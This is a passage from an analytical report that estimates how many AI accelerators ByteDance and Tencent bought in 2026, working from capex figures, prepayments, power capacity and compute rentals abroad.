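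The main doubt is whether "AI processors" means bare chips. If the 85 billion yuan also covers the servers around them, and chips make up 72% of the price, as they do in an H100 server, the bare chips would cost about 61 billion yuan. ByteDance's chip share would then be 38%.

### Why a conditional budget isn't a purchase

ByteDance also reportedly budgeted 100 billion yuan for Nvidia chips if H200 sales to China went ahead. This is better read as an alternative to the 85 billion, because it is too large to be part of that figure and the two together would come to 185 billion, more than the entire plan. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, likewise noted that ByteDance might spend more on processors if the restrictions on Nvidia eased. If chips made up 53% of capex, spending 100 billion yuan on them would require total capex of about 190 billion.

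The condition was never fully met. By November, large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each. At $20,000 per chip, 100 billion yuan would have bought about 700,000, so treating the budget as money spent would have overstated ByteDance's H200 deliveries roughly seventyfold. Even the 100,000 chips that the United States allowed each company would have cost only 14 billion yuan.

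ByteDance could have spent the money on Chinese chips or on renting compute abroad, or kept it. Only buying Chinese chips would add to its holdings, and they would probably provide fewer H100e per yuan than H200s. Feng reported that ByteDance had already shifted more of its budget toward domestic chips.

### Other suppliers and ByteDance's own chips

Because of the shift, a count of ByteDance's accelerators has to cover many more types of chip. Huawei and Cambricon were already large suppliers, and Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Shanghai company, was set to become the third, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu* (2026).

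Reports disagree on how far ByteDance's deal with Iluvatar had gone. On 15 June 2026, ByteDance was in talks with Iluvatar and Baidu, according to ARY News' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026). Three days later, Liu (2026) reported that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar processors at a favorable price. A week after that, Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, described a plan to buy at least 50,000. If each processor cost about 60,000 yuan, close to the price of Cambricon's Siyuan 590, 50,000 would cost 3 billion yuan. That is less than 4% of the 85 billion yuan processor budget, so whether ByteDance had already bought them matters little to the total.

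ByteDance's custom chips could matter more. In April 2026 the American chip designer Qualcomm announced a custom-chip deal with an unnamed hyperscaler, which Bloomberg identified a month later as ByteDance, according to Asia Tech Review. The two companies plan to develop chips specialized for heavy workloads in ByteDance's data centers. In October ByteDance was also in advanced talks to buy custom data center chips from Taiwan's MediaTek (TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026)). It is also developing its own inference chips, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026).

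Some in-house chips are general-purpose processors rather than AI accelerators. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, reported that ByteDance was working with Qualcomm on a general-purpose processor, with mass production planned for the second half of 2027. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely*, wrote that ByteDance wanted an AI accelerator ready within months and said Qualcomm was helping to secure manufacturing capacity, as it was for the CPU. These may be two chips, or the CPU may have been misreported as an accelerator.

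Custom chips may be cheaper and less powerful than the ones they replace, so switching to them could raise ByteDance's chip count while lowering its total computing power. Suppose ByteDance moves 10 billion yuan from chips that cost 120,000 yuan and provide 0.4 H100e to custom chips that cost 50,000 yuan and provide 0.15. The number of chips rises from 83,000 to 200,000, but computing power falls from 33,000 H100e to 30,000. ByteDance would save less per chip than Alibaba does with T-Head, because Qualcomm and MediaTek need to make a profit.

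Few of the custom chips are likely to be in use by the end of 2026, and supply may stay tight after that. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) describes a shortage of substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine. ByteDance is reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030, which is more than its 2026 budget for complete AI processors, even though a substrate is normally a small part of a processor's cost. Either ByteDance expects to make an enormous number of chips, or the figure includes much more than substrates.

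### From the budgets to chips

The next table applies the formula to the 2026 figures, with a chip share of 53%. It uses the central price and speed for Alibaba's purchased chips, 120,000 yuan and 0.4 H100e per bare chip. The 270 billion yuan figure is about the geometric mean of the lowest and highest figures, 160 billion and 470 billion.

| Capex in 2026, yuan | Spent on accelerators, yuan | Accelerators bought | H100e bought |
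|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 85 billion | 710,000 | 280,000 |
| 200 billion | 106 billion | 880,000 | 350,000 |
| 270 billion | 143 billion | 1.2 million | 480,000 |
| 470 billion | 249 billion | 2.1 million | 830,000 |

The uncertainty about capex alone makes the highest result almost three times the lowest, and the other inputs widen the range much further. With the smallest budget, a 38% chip share, a price of 150,000 yuan and 0.3 H100e per chip, ByteDance would get about 410,000 accelerators, worth 120,000 H100e. With the largest budget, a 57% share, a price of 80,000 yuan and 0.5 H100e per chip, it would get 3.3 million, worth 1.7 million H100e. The high estimate of computing power is about 14 times the low one, compared with eight times for Alibaba.

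If the errors are independent, the range is roughly 620,000 to 2.4 million accelerators, or 230,000 to 990,000 H100e. If ByteDance published accounts showing capex of exactly 270 billion yuan, the range for computing power would narrow to about 290,000 to 760,000 H100e.

A site in Inner Mongolia allows a rough check that doesn't need a chip share. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the data center holds 123,000 H100e of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and cost $8.4 billion, including the buildings. Epoch AI thinks the chips may belong to ByteDance but calls this speculative. At the site's cost of about $68,000 per H100e, $23 billion would buy about 340,000 H100e and $70 billion about a million, roughly a fifth more than the formula gives. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong, because the site's cost is also an estimate and the check assumes that all of ByteDance's capex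 goes to sites like this one.

Holdings also include chips from earlier years. With the lower figure for 2025, ByteDance's reported spending for 2024 and 2025 totals 230 billion yuan. If 38–53% of that went to accelerators, ByteDance spent 87–122 billion yuan on them. At about 85,000 yuan each, that would buy 1.0–1.4 million H20s, equivalent to only 150,000–210,000 H100e. That would be most of the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China received in total, so ByteDance presumably bought many other chips too, or spent less on chips than this estimate assumes.

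### Checking the result against electric power

Chips need electricity and space, so a company's data center capacity limits how many it can run. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity in operation. They estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of that, or roughly 4.8 gigawatts, excluding its overseas clusters.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at the Inner Mongolia site uses 221 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per H100e. If ByteDance filled all 4.8 gigawatts with similar equipment, it could run about 2.7 million H100e. The 480,000 H100e in the central estimate for 2026 would need about 0.9 gigawatts, and the 1.7 million in the most extreme case would need about 3 gigawatts. Because both fit within 4.8 gigawatts, this check can rule out much higher counts but can't help choose between 160 and 470 billion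 yuan.

The 4.8 gigawatts covers more than AI. ByteDance also needs ordinary servers to store and deliver videos, process orders in its online shops and run its other apps, and it already had many of them before it launched its Doubao chatbot in 2023. SemiAnalysis doesn't separate AI capacity from the rest in this model, though it plans to add that later. Operating capacity may also include space that a landlord has handed over but ByteDance hasn't yet filled with machines.

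The spending reports support this. Filling 4.8 gigawatts with AI hardware would cost about $144 billion at the American figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. ByteDance's reported capex for 2024 through 2026 totals only about $106 billion, even using the highest figure for each year. The lowest figures total about $55 billion, enough to fill less than two-fifths of the capacity.

The capacity figure is uncertain because published estimates of China's total differ by a factor of 15. Goldman Sachs expected 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, more than SemiAnalysis counted in September 2026. SemiAnalysis's one-fifth share for ByteDance should be applied only to SemiAnalysis's own total. A fifth of Goldman's total would be 6 gigawatts, but that would be wrong for ByteDance if Goldman's total is larger because it includes more data centers that ByteDance doesn't use.

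The check should exclude capacity that ByteDance is still negotiating for. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) cites Chinese media reports from September that the company was discussing another 5–6 gigawatts in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Filling that capacity with AI hardware would cost $150–180 billion at American prices, more than ByteDance's entire 2027 capex even if that reached $100 billion.

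## Tencent: when spending, payment and delivery fall in different quarters

Tencent publishes its capex every quarter, so its total spending is much easier to determine than ByteDance's. The timing is harder to work out, because Tencent can pay for computing power in one quarter, record equipment in another and start using it in a third. In 2026 the amounts became so large that mixing up these stages could change a chip count by hundreds of thousands.

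| Capex, billion yuan | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | – | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| April–June | about 8.7 | 19.1 | 52.8 |
| July–September | about 17.1 | 13.0 | 81.4 |
| October–December | – | 19.6 | not yet reported |
| Total | 76.8 | 79.2 | 166.2 (nine months) |

Most of the quarterly figures come from Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) for the June quarter and from its results for the September quarter, which also include nine-month totals. Subtracting those totals from the full-year totals gives the figures for the last quarter of 2025.

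The two approximate figures for 2024 come from year-on-year growth rates. Tencent (2025) reported that capex rose 119% in April–June 2025, and Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reported that it fell 24% in July–September. Subtracting both figures from the 2024 total leaves about 51 billion yuan for the first and last quarters combined.

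### Why capex fell in 2025 and then jumped

Tencent's capex was 13.0 billion yuan in July–September 2025, about a third less than in the previous quarter. On the earnings call, Tencent (2025) attributed the drop to the limited availability of AI chips and said that neither its AI strategy nor its expectations of demand had changed. It had planned to spend a low-teens percentage of its revenue on capex that year, but now expected to spend less. Management said Tencent had enough GPUs for its own use, so the shortage mainly limited how much computing power it could sell to cloud customers.

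It isn't clear how the shortage affected the chip share. Buying fewer chips would lower it, but Tencent was also spending less on construction, which would raise it. Its "non-operating" capex, which includes construction, fell by 59% to about 1 billion yuan.

Yoo reported in May 2026 that Tencent expected capex to rise sharply, especially in the second half of the year, because Chinese-designed chips were becoming "more available each month". Capex then reached 81.4 billion yuan in July–September, about 39% of revenue. Forecasters had expected 55.4 billion, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026).

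Spending rose more than sixfold, from 13.0 to 81.4 billion yuan, but Tencent's chip purchases probably didn't grow that much. The earlier quarter was unusually weak, and the later one was only about 4.1 times the 2025 quarterly average of 19.8 billion. Equipment has also become more expensive. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said prices were high in 2026 and would stay high in 2027 before falling substantially in 2028, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). He didn't give a percentage, but if prices were 25% higher than in 2025, 4.1 times the spending would buy only about 3.3 times as much equipment.

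### Why capex and payments differ

Tencent usually pays its server suppliers 60 days after they bill it. If it bought everything on these terms and spent evenly through each quarter, its payments in a quarter would cover two-thirds of the previous quarter's capex and one-third of the current quarter's. The table compares this prediction with the actual payments, in billions of yuan.

| Quarter | Capex | Capex payments | Payments predicted by a 60-day delay |
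|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| October–December 2025 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 15.2 |
| April–June 2026 | 52.8 | 59.3 | 38.9 |
| July–September 2026 | 81.4 | 65.1 | 62.3 |

The delay explains the first and last rows fairly well. In July–September 2025 Tencent was still paying for the larger purchases of the previous quarter. An analyst who used payments instead of capex would have estimated about 50% more chips for that quarter, even though chips were scarce at the time. A year later capex was growing so fast that payments lagged behind it.

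Tencent paid more than predicted in all four quarters, including about 20 billion yuan more in April–June 2026. It may have paid deposits on equipment that hadn't arrived, or suppliers may have demanded faster payment.

Over the four quarters in the table, capex and payments each add up to about 167 billion yuan. The exact match is a coincidence, but it shows that the choice of measure matters much less over several quarters than in any single one.

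### The third quarter of 2026

Tencent's cash flow for July–September 2026 includes prepayments for compute, a much larger item that is easy to miss. Wei (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*, gives the figures in the middle column of the table below, and also Tencent's free cash flow without these prepayments. Free cash flow here is cash from operations minus payments for capex, media content and leases.

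| Billion yuan | As reported | Without compute prepayments |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 2.6 | 88.6 |
| Capex payments | −65.1 | −65.1 |
| Media content payments | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| Lease payments | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Free cash flow | −69.1 | +16.9 |

The two free cash flow figures differ by 86.0 billion yuan, which must be the amount of the prepayments. Zhidongxi's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) gives the same number. Adding the prepayments back to the 2.6 billion of cash from operations gives the 88.6 billion in the last column.

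In the previous quarter, Tencent reported free cash flow of −13.8 billion yuan, or +37.6 billion without the prepayments, so by the same calculation it prepaid 51.4 billion. From April to September, the prepayments came to about 137 billion yuan, slightly more than its capex of 134 billion.

Yicai Global and Zheng (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*, both describe "cash capex" as another name for prepayments, but 86.0 billion yuan can't be part of capex payments that total 65.1 billion.

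The quarter's capex was only 81.4 billion, so it can't include all of the prepayments. Tencent's definition of capex doesn't mention prepayments, and money paid for undelivered computing power probably counts as capex only if and when Tencent receives an asset.

### Do the prepayments buy chips or rented compute?

Tencent hasn't said whether it will own the computing power it has prepaid for. It calls the payments "prepayments for compute procurement" and says they support its Hy models, its office assistant WorkBuddy, AI features in WeChat and its cloud customers. Either purchased or rented servers could support all of these.

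The accounts suggest that much of the money is for rented compute. Tencent follows international accounting standards, under which cash paid for equipment normally counts as an investing cash flow. But it records these prepayments as operating cash flows, as companies normally do with advance payments for a service. Its operating costs for technical infrastructure, excluding depreciation, also rose from 7.5 billion yuan in April–June 2025 to 15.2 billion a year later. Rented compute could explain part of that increase, although these costs probably also include things like electricity and network capacity.

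On the November earnings call, however, Tencent referred to the payments as capex prepayments. It also advised analysts to use the 65 billion yuan of cash capex instead of the 81 billion recorded in the accounts, to avoid double counting. This advice would make sense if some of the prepaid money later became capex. It could also just be a warning to people forecasting Tencent's cash balance, who might otherwise subtract the value of equipment that Tencent hasn't yet paid for, then subtract the payments for it as well.

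The balance sheet is inconclusive. "Prepayments, deposits and other assets" rose by 93 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, far more than the 51.4 billion yuan Tencent prepaid for compute in April–June. The rest could include earlier compute prepayments, equipment deposits or unrelated assets. The value of Tencent's leased assets rose by only 0.4 billion yuan, so if the contracts were leases, most probably hadn't started by the end of June.

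More likely than not, most of the 137 billion yuan is for compute that Tencent won't own. An estimate of its holdings should therefore leave out the prepayments until there is evidence that they were for equipment.

Some of the prepaid compute may never arrive. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said that Tencent had now signed long-term contracts, so prepayments would fall and might reverse in some quarters. Tencent attributed the possible reversals to the cancellation of contracts it had already prepaid. Lau said that recent restrictions had reduced the advanced compute that Chinese companies could rent or build abroad. That could be one reason for the cancellations, though Tencent didn't say so.

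### How one order can appear several times

In a hypothetical example, Tencent orders servers with 50,000 accelerators for 10 billion yuan, or 200,000 yuan per accelerator including its share of the server and network. Tencent prepays 40% and pays the rest 60 days after delivery.

| Date | Event | Cash paid | Capex recorded | Accelerators owned | Accelerators running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Tencent places the order and prepays | 4 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
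| August | The servers arrive | 0 | 10 billion | 50,000 | 0 |
| October | Tencent pays the rest | 6 billion | 0 | 50,000 | 0 |
| November | Tencent starts using the servers | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Capex gives the right number of chips in the right quarter. Cash payments give the right total but put 20,000 chips in April, four months before delivery, and the other 30,000 in October, two months after.

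Adding the prepayment to capex counts the same money twice. The total becomes 14 billion yuan, which implies 70,000 accelerators instead of 50,000. Adding the October payment as well brings the total to 20 billion yuan, which implies 100,000.

If the order were for rented compute, Tencent would still make the April prepayment, but it would record no capex in August and the supplier would own the chips. An analyst who treated the 4 billion yuan as a purchase would wrongly count 20,000 accelerators as Tencent's.

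The same mistake would more than double the estimate for July–September 2026. If chips account for 30% of capex and a bare chip costs 120,000 yuan, capex of 81.4 billion yuan implies about 200,000 accelerators. Adding the 86.0 billion yuan of prepayments would raise that to about 420,000.

### How long chips take to enter service

Tencent doesn't publish how long it waits between ordering a chip and using it, but its accounts contain two rough clues about the later part of that wait.

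The first comes from its property and equipment, which were worth 49.0 billion yuan more at the end of June 2026 than at the start of the year. Adding back 17.9 billion of depreciation and subtracting the 2.6 billion fall in unfinished construction gives roughly 64 billion yuan of additions, in a half-year when capex was 84.7 billion. Some of the 20 billion difference was presumably software, intellectual property and other items that Tencent lists separately. The rest may be equipment that Tencent had counted in capex but not yet recorded as property and equipment, as seems to have happened in 2024.

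Depreciation is a better guide to when equipment starts working, because a company normally begins to depreciate a server when it is ready for use. Tencent's depreciation of property and equipment rose from 9.6 billion yuan in April–June 2026 to 12.0 billion in July–September. If the new equipment lasts five years, or 20 quarters, the extra 2.4 billion per quarter implies about 49 billion yuan of additional equipment in service.

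That increase runs from the average for one quarter to the average for the next, so it is best compared with half of each quarter's capex, about 67 billion yuan in total. Computer equipment made up 83% of capex in 2024 and 2025, which would put equipment spending at about 56 billion. Most of Tencent's new equipment therefore seems to enter service after a delay of perhaps weeks rather than many months. This is only a rough check. A four-year life would lower the 49 billion to 39 billion and imply a longer delay, while old servers reaching the end of their depreciation would cause the estimate to miss some of the new ones.

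The delay between order and delivery could be much longer. A long-term contract might supply computing power over several years, so the date of a prepayment is weak evidence of when any chips will arrive.

### The 2027 budget for Nvidia chips

Tencent expects quarterly cash capex to stay near its peak for the rest of 2026 and through 2027, then probably decline. Four quarters at 65 billion yuan would total 260 billion yuan.

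According to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026), Reuters reported in December 2026 that Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. People familiar with the company's plans said that, after the United States tightened its restrictions, Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia-related budget to Chinese suppliers.

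The 30 billion yuan Nvidia budget is useful because it covers only chips, so it needs no assumption about the chip share of capex. It equals about 12% of Tencent's 260 billion yuan capex, or 6% if Tencent moves half of it. Tencent's total accelerator spending could be higher, because the 30 billion is a minimum and covers only Nvidia. Huawei is likely to remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier, and Enflame, a chip designer Tencent has invested in, could also receive more money. If accelerators took 30% of Tencent's capex, they would cost 78 billion yuan, more than twice the Nvidia budget.

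Moving money to Chinese suppliers doesn't increase the total either. An analyst who raised the estimate of Tencent's spending on Chinese chips by 15 billion yuan would have to lower the estimate for Nvidia chips by the same amount.

The change could still affect how much computing power Tencent gets. At the H200's official price of about 140,000 yuan, 30 billion yuan would buy 214,000 chips, or about the same number of H100e. If Tencent spent half the money on Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 180,000 yuan each, it would get about 170,000 H100e in total, a fifth less. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, so this is only a comparison of prices.

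TechNode gives no comparable amounts for the other two companies. Alibaba is concentrating more on its T-Head chips, while ByteDance plans to put more money into its own processors and to buy from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three had decided how much spending to move. Chinese factories have limited capacity, and restrictions limit Chinese chip designers' access to advanced factories abroad, so some of the money may not buy chips in 2027.

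Enflame's sales figures may eventually help check part of Tencent's spending. Eastmoney reports that direct sales to Tencent made up 77.58% of Enflame's sales in 2025. Multiplying that share by Enflame's 2025 revenue would give an estimate of how much Tencent paid it directly, though Tencent may also have received Enflame chips inside servers from other suppliers.

### How many accelerators Tencent bought in 2026

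The estimate below uses Tencent's recorded capex rather than its capex payments, and leaves out the compute prepayments. Tencent had recorded 166.2 billion yuan by the end of September. For October–December, the central case adds 65 billion, in line with management's guidance that cash capex would stay near its peak. The low case adds 50 billion, and the high case adds 81.4 billion, the same as the previous quarter.

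The central estimate is that chips account for 35% of capex. This follows from assuming that computer equipment is 83% of capex, as in 2024 and 2025, that three-quarters of this equipment is for AI, and that accelerators make up 57% of the cost of AI hardware. The three-quarters figure is a guess, set higher than the half used earlier as an illustration because AI probably accounts for most of the growth in spending since 2025. The chip share would be 25% if only about half of the equipment were for AI, and 45% if nearly all of it were.

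Prices and H100e per chip are the same as for Alibaba's purchased chips.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex in 2026, yuan | 216 billion | 231 billion | 248 billion |
| Chip share | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Price per bare chip, yuan | 150,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| H100e per chip | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Accelerators bought | 360,000 | 670,000 | 1.4 million |
| H100e bought | 110,000 | 270,000 | 700,000 |

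If the errors are independent, the range is roughly 450,000 to 1.1 million accelerators, or 160,000 to 460,000 H100e. About 480,000 of the 670,000 accelerators in the central case correspond to capex Tencent had already reported by September, and the rest depend on the forecast for the last quarter.

The choice of spending figure can affect the estimate as much as the chip price does. In the next table, only the spending figure changes, while the chip share and price stay at their central values.

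| Spending figure | Yuan | Accelerators implied |
|---|---|---|
| Capex for January–September | 166 billion | 480,000 |
| The same, plus 65 billion for October–December | 231 billion | 670,000 |
| Capex for January–September plus compute prepayments | 304 billion | 890,000 |
| Capex for July–September, multiplied by four | 326 billion | 950,000 |

The last two figures are too high for 2026. Multiplying the September quarter by four treats the largest quarter on record as typical of the year, and adding the prepayments counts compute that Tencent hadn't received and may only be renting.

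The prepayments could still add many chips in later years. If all 137 billion yuan were for AI hardware that Tencent will own, and accelerators made up 57% of the cost, the money would pay for about 650,000 chips at 120,000 yuan each. That is almost as many as the central estimate for all of 2026. If the contracts are for rented compute, they will add nothing to Tencent's holdings.

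## Spending and renting outside China

The same AI server can appear in a Chinese company's accounts in several ways, depending on who owns the server and who owns the building that houses it. This matters most abroad, because foreign cloud companies can buy Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China and rent them to Chinese customers.

### Who owns the chips and where the cost appears

| Arrangement | Cost of the chips | Cost of the building | Owner of the chips |
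|---|---|---|---|
| Own chips in its own foreign data center | Capex | Capex | The Chinese company |
| Own chips in a leased building | Capex | Lease, or operating cost | The Chinese company |
| Chips rented from another company | Operating cost, or lease | Part of the rent | The other company |

ByteDance has some foreign capex. According to *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*, it set aside $350 million to build data centers around Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. Any chips it installed there would be capex on top of that, and they would count as ByteDance's holdings even if it leased the building.

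Rented chips are harder to classify. Under the international accounting rules that Tencent follows, a contract is a lease if it gives the customer control of particular equipment for a set period. Sole use of specific racks for five years would probably qualify. If the supplier only promises an amount of computing power and chooses which servers provide it, the contract is for a service and the rent is an operating cost.

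The supplier owns the chips in both cases. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* likewise attributes chips to the cloud provider, not to the company that uses the compute. Its figures for China therefore leave out any chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds.

Capex figures can include long rentals. Microsoft, for example, includes finance leases, which resemble purchases, in its reported capex. Tencent's definition of capex doesn't mention leases, and Alibaba reports capex as cash paid. ByteDance's leaked budgets could include some leases, which would make its chip purchases look larger than they are.

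### ByteDance and Oracle in Johor

The largest known rental is in Johor. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) write in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* that Oracle's relationship with ByteDance made the state the world's second-largest AI hub.

Neither company has published the size of their cluster, which may be at a campus run by the data center company DayOne. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts the campus at about 584,000 H100e in October 2026, with 473 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a cost of $17.9 billion. The campus had 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 282,000 in January 2026.

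Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips at the Johor campus as unknown, so the link to Oracle and ByteDance is circumstantial. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) describes ByteDance as DayOne's largest customer and reports that Oracle would lease DayOne buildings in Batam, Indonesia. Epoch AI thinks the Johor campus uses H100s and B300s, which ByteDance couldn't buy without a US license. An informal forecast put the largest Oracle–ByteDance cluster in Southeast Asia at about 250,000 B300-equivalents (roughly 625,000 H100e) by the summer of 2026, which is close to the size of the campus.

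There are also reasons to doubt that the whole campus is Oracle's. Oracle pledged to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, according to *Malaysia bags another cloud deal from U.S. Big Tech* (Lim, 2024), but at $30 billion per gigawatt, the campus's computer hardware would cost about $14 billion, more than twice as much. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* places large AI facilities of both ByteDance and Oracle at a different site, Sedenak Tech Park, so the cluster could be somewhere else or spread over several sites.

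Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, about half of which could have gone to Abilene. The other half would roughly cover the 248,000 H100e that the Johor campus gained between the end of 2024 and January 2026, but would leave very little for Oracle's other data centers.

If Oracle does supply the chips, then DayOne pays for the building, Oracle leases it and buys the servers, and ByteDance pays Oracle for computing. The chips are part of Oracle's capex and, under Epoch AI's rule, part of Oracle's holdings. Counting them as ByteDance's too would count them twice in a world total.

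The rent ByteDance pays is not public. Epoch AI's cost model uses annual factors of 0.24 for hardware and 0.13 for the facility. Applying them to $14.2 billion of hardware and $3.7 billion for everything else gives a rough estimate of $3.9 billion a year, or 26 billion yuan at 6.75 yuan to the dollar. To rent the whole campus, ByteDance would have to pay at least that much, plus electricity, for Oracle not to lose money. The estimate is about a tenth of the 270 billion yuan used as a middle figure for ByteDance's 2026 capex, and the rent would probably be in addition to that capex.

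### Smaller suppliers: Aolani and Nscale

ByteDance also plans to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani buys and owns the servers. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* puts the hardware cost at more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip including its share of the server. At 2.5 H100e per B200, the full cluster would provide about 90,000 H100e.

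Most of the cluster was still only planned at the time of the report. Aolani said it was operating with about $100 million of hardware, enough for perhaps 1,400 B200s. Counting the whole plan as installed would have overstated the cluster's size about 25-fold.

A calculation based on capex has to count the chips in a deal like this as Aolani's, because ByteDance's capex didn't pay for them. Someone who wants to know how much computing power ByteDance can use could reasonably treat ByteDance as the real owner. If a small supplier buys chips for a single customer that uses all of them until they are obsolete, the customer has most of the control that ownership would give it.

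A supplier's documents can reveal a rental that the customer has not disclosed. Nscale, a British cloud company, did not mention ByteDance directly when it filed for a US stock market listing, but Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, traced one of its customers, Spring (SG), to ByteDance. Spring had access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway (about 5,000 H100e) and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

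### Tencent's contract with Oracle

*Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) reports that Tencent's largest compute rental outside China covers 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia and costs about $7 billion over five years. *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (ServerNews, 2026) identifies the Financial Times as the original source.

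The number of rented chips follows from the rent:

chips rented = yearly rent ÷ (hourly price per chip × 8,760 hours)

Tencent rents 100,000 chips for $1.4 billion a year, or about $1.60 per chip per hour. Downing puts that 43% below the standard rate for an H100, which implies a standard rate of about $2.80. An analyst who knew only the yearly rent and used the standard rate would have estimated 57,000 chips.

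Neither company has disclosed the type of chip. Tencent will pay $70,000 per chip over the five years. Epoch AI's figures for the DayOne campus imply that the capacity added there since 2024 cost about $29,000 per H100e, or $73,000 per B300, including the building. If Oracle supplied B300s at that cost, Tencent's rent wouldn't cover it, even before electricity. Older chips such as H100s or H200s therefore seem more likely, unless Oracle expects to earn a lot from the chips after the contract ends. If they are H100s or H200s, Tencent is renting about 100,000 H100e, more than a third of the 270,000 that its 2026 capex probably bought.

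ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) estimates that 30% of the contract was due upfront, which would be $2.1 billion, or about 14 billion yuan. That would account for only a tenth of the 137 billion yuan that Tencent prepaid for compute between April and September. If the rest were also 30% deposits on similar contracts, Tencent would have rented about 970,000 chips, which is hard to believe. Either its other suppliers required much larger deposits, or some of the money was for something else.

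ChinaTechNews also attributes the 176% jump in Tencent's second-quarter capex mainly to advance payments for AI computing and data centers. But Tencent's accounts exclude compute prepayments from capex, so those payments can't explain the jump.

### How much capex goes abroad

None of the three companies publishes a split between domestic and foreign capex, and SiliconANGLE's account of ByteDance's 160 billion yuan plan doesn't include one either. It describes leasing more foreign data centers as ByteDance's backup plan, which would mostly add rent rather than capex. The remaining evidence supports only rough guesses at the split.

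| Company | Evidence | Possible foreign share of capex |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $25 billion commitment in Southeast Asia for TikTok | about 12%, if spread over five years and all capex |
| Tencent | at least 30 billion yuan for Nvidia chips in 2027 | 0–12% |
| Alibaba | plans to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad | no figure; over 11–15% if Tencent's whole 30 billion is foreign capex |

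The ByteDance figure is based on comparing $5 billion a year with capex of 270 billion yuan. Tencent's share is so uncertain because its Nvidia budget may include rent. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) describes a Tencent budget for "renting and buying" Nvidia chips and related hardware, and separately cites one source for the 30 billion yuan figure. At the H200's official price, 30 billion yuan would buy more than twice the 100,000 chips that the United States allowed each company. So Tencent probably planned to spend some of the money on rent or expected further licenses.

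AsiaOne reports only that Alibaba plans to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware outside China. Alibaba's recent capex is 202–271 billion yuan a year, so 30 billion yuan would be 11–15% of it. The true share could be higher, or much lower if most of the spending is rent.

A foreign share of about a tenth is a reasonable assumption for all three companies, but anything from almost nothing to a quarter would fit the evidence.

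### How foreign spending changes the estimate

Even a small foreign share of spending can noticeably raise the estimate of computing power, because a yuan buys more computing power abroad. If Tencent used its full allowance of 100,000 H200s in 2026 and kept them all outside China, they would cost 13.5 billion yuan at $20,000 each. That is a sixth of the 81 billion yuan for accelerators in the central estimate. The other 67 billion would buy about 560,000 chips, under the usual assumptions that each costs 120,000 yuan and provides 0.4 H100e.

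Tencent would then have bought 660,000 accelerators, close to the 670,000 in the original estimate, but their total computing power would be a fifth higher, at 325,000 H100e instead of 270,000.

More generally, the domestic-only estimate of H100e should be multiplied by

1 + w × (r − 1)

where w is the share of accelerator spending that goes abroad and r is the number of H100e that a yuan buys there, relative to China. In this example r is about 2.2. If w is 10%, computing power is 12% higher, and if w is 25%, it is about 31% higher.

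The advantage is even larger with Blackwell chips. Aolani's planned cluster costs about $28,000 per H100e, including servers and networking. Chinese hardware costs about $78,000 on the same basis if accelerators make up 57% of the total, so r is about 2.8. The gap is wider still on China's grey market, where dealers were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300s. Eight B200s cost about $560,000 in Aolani's plan.

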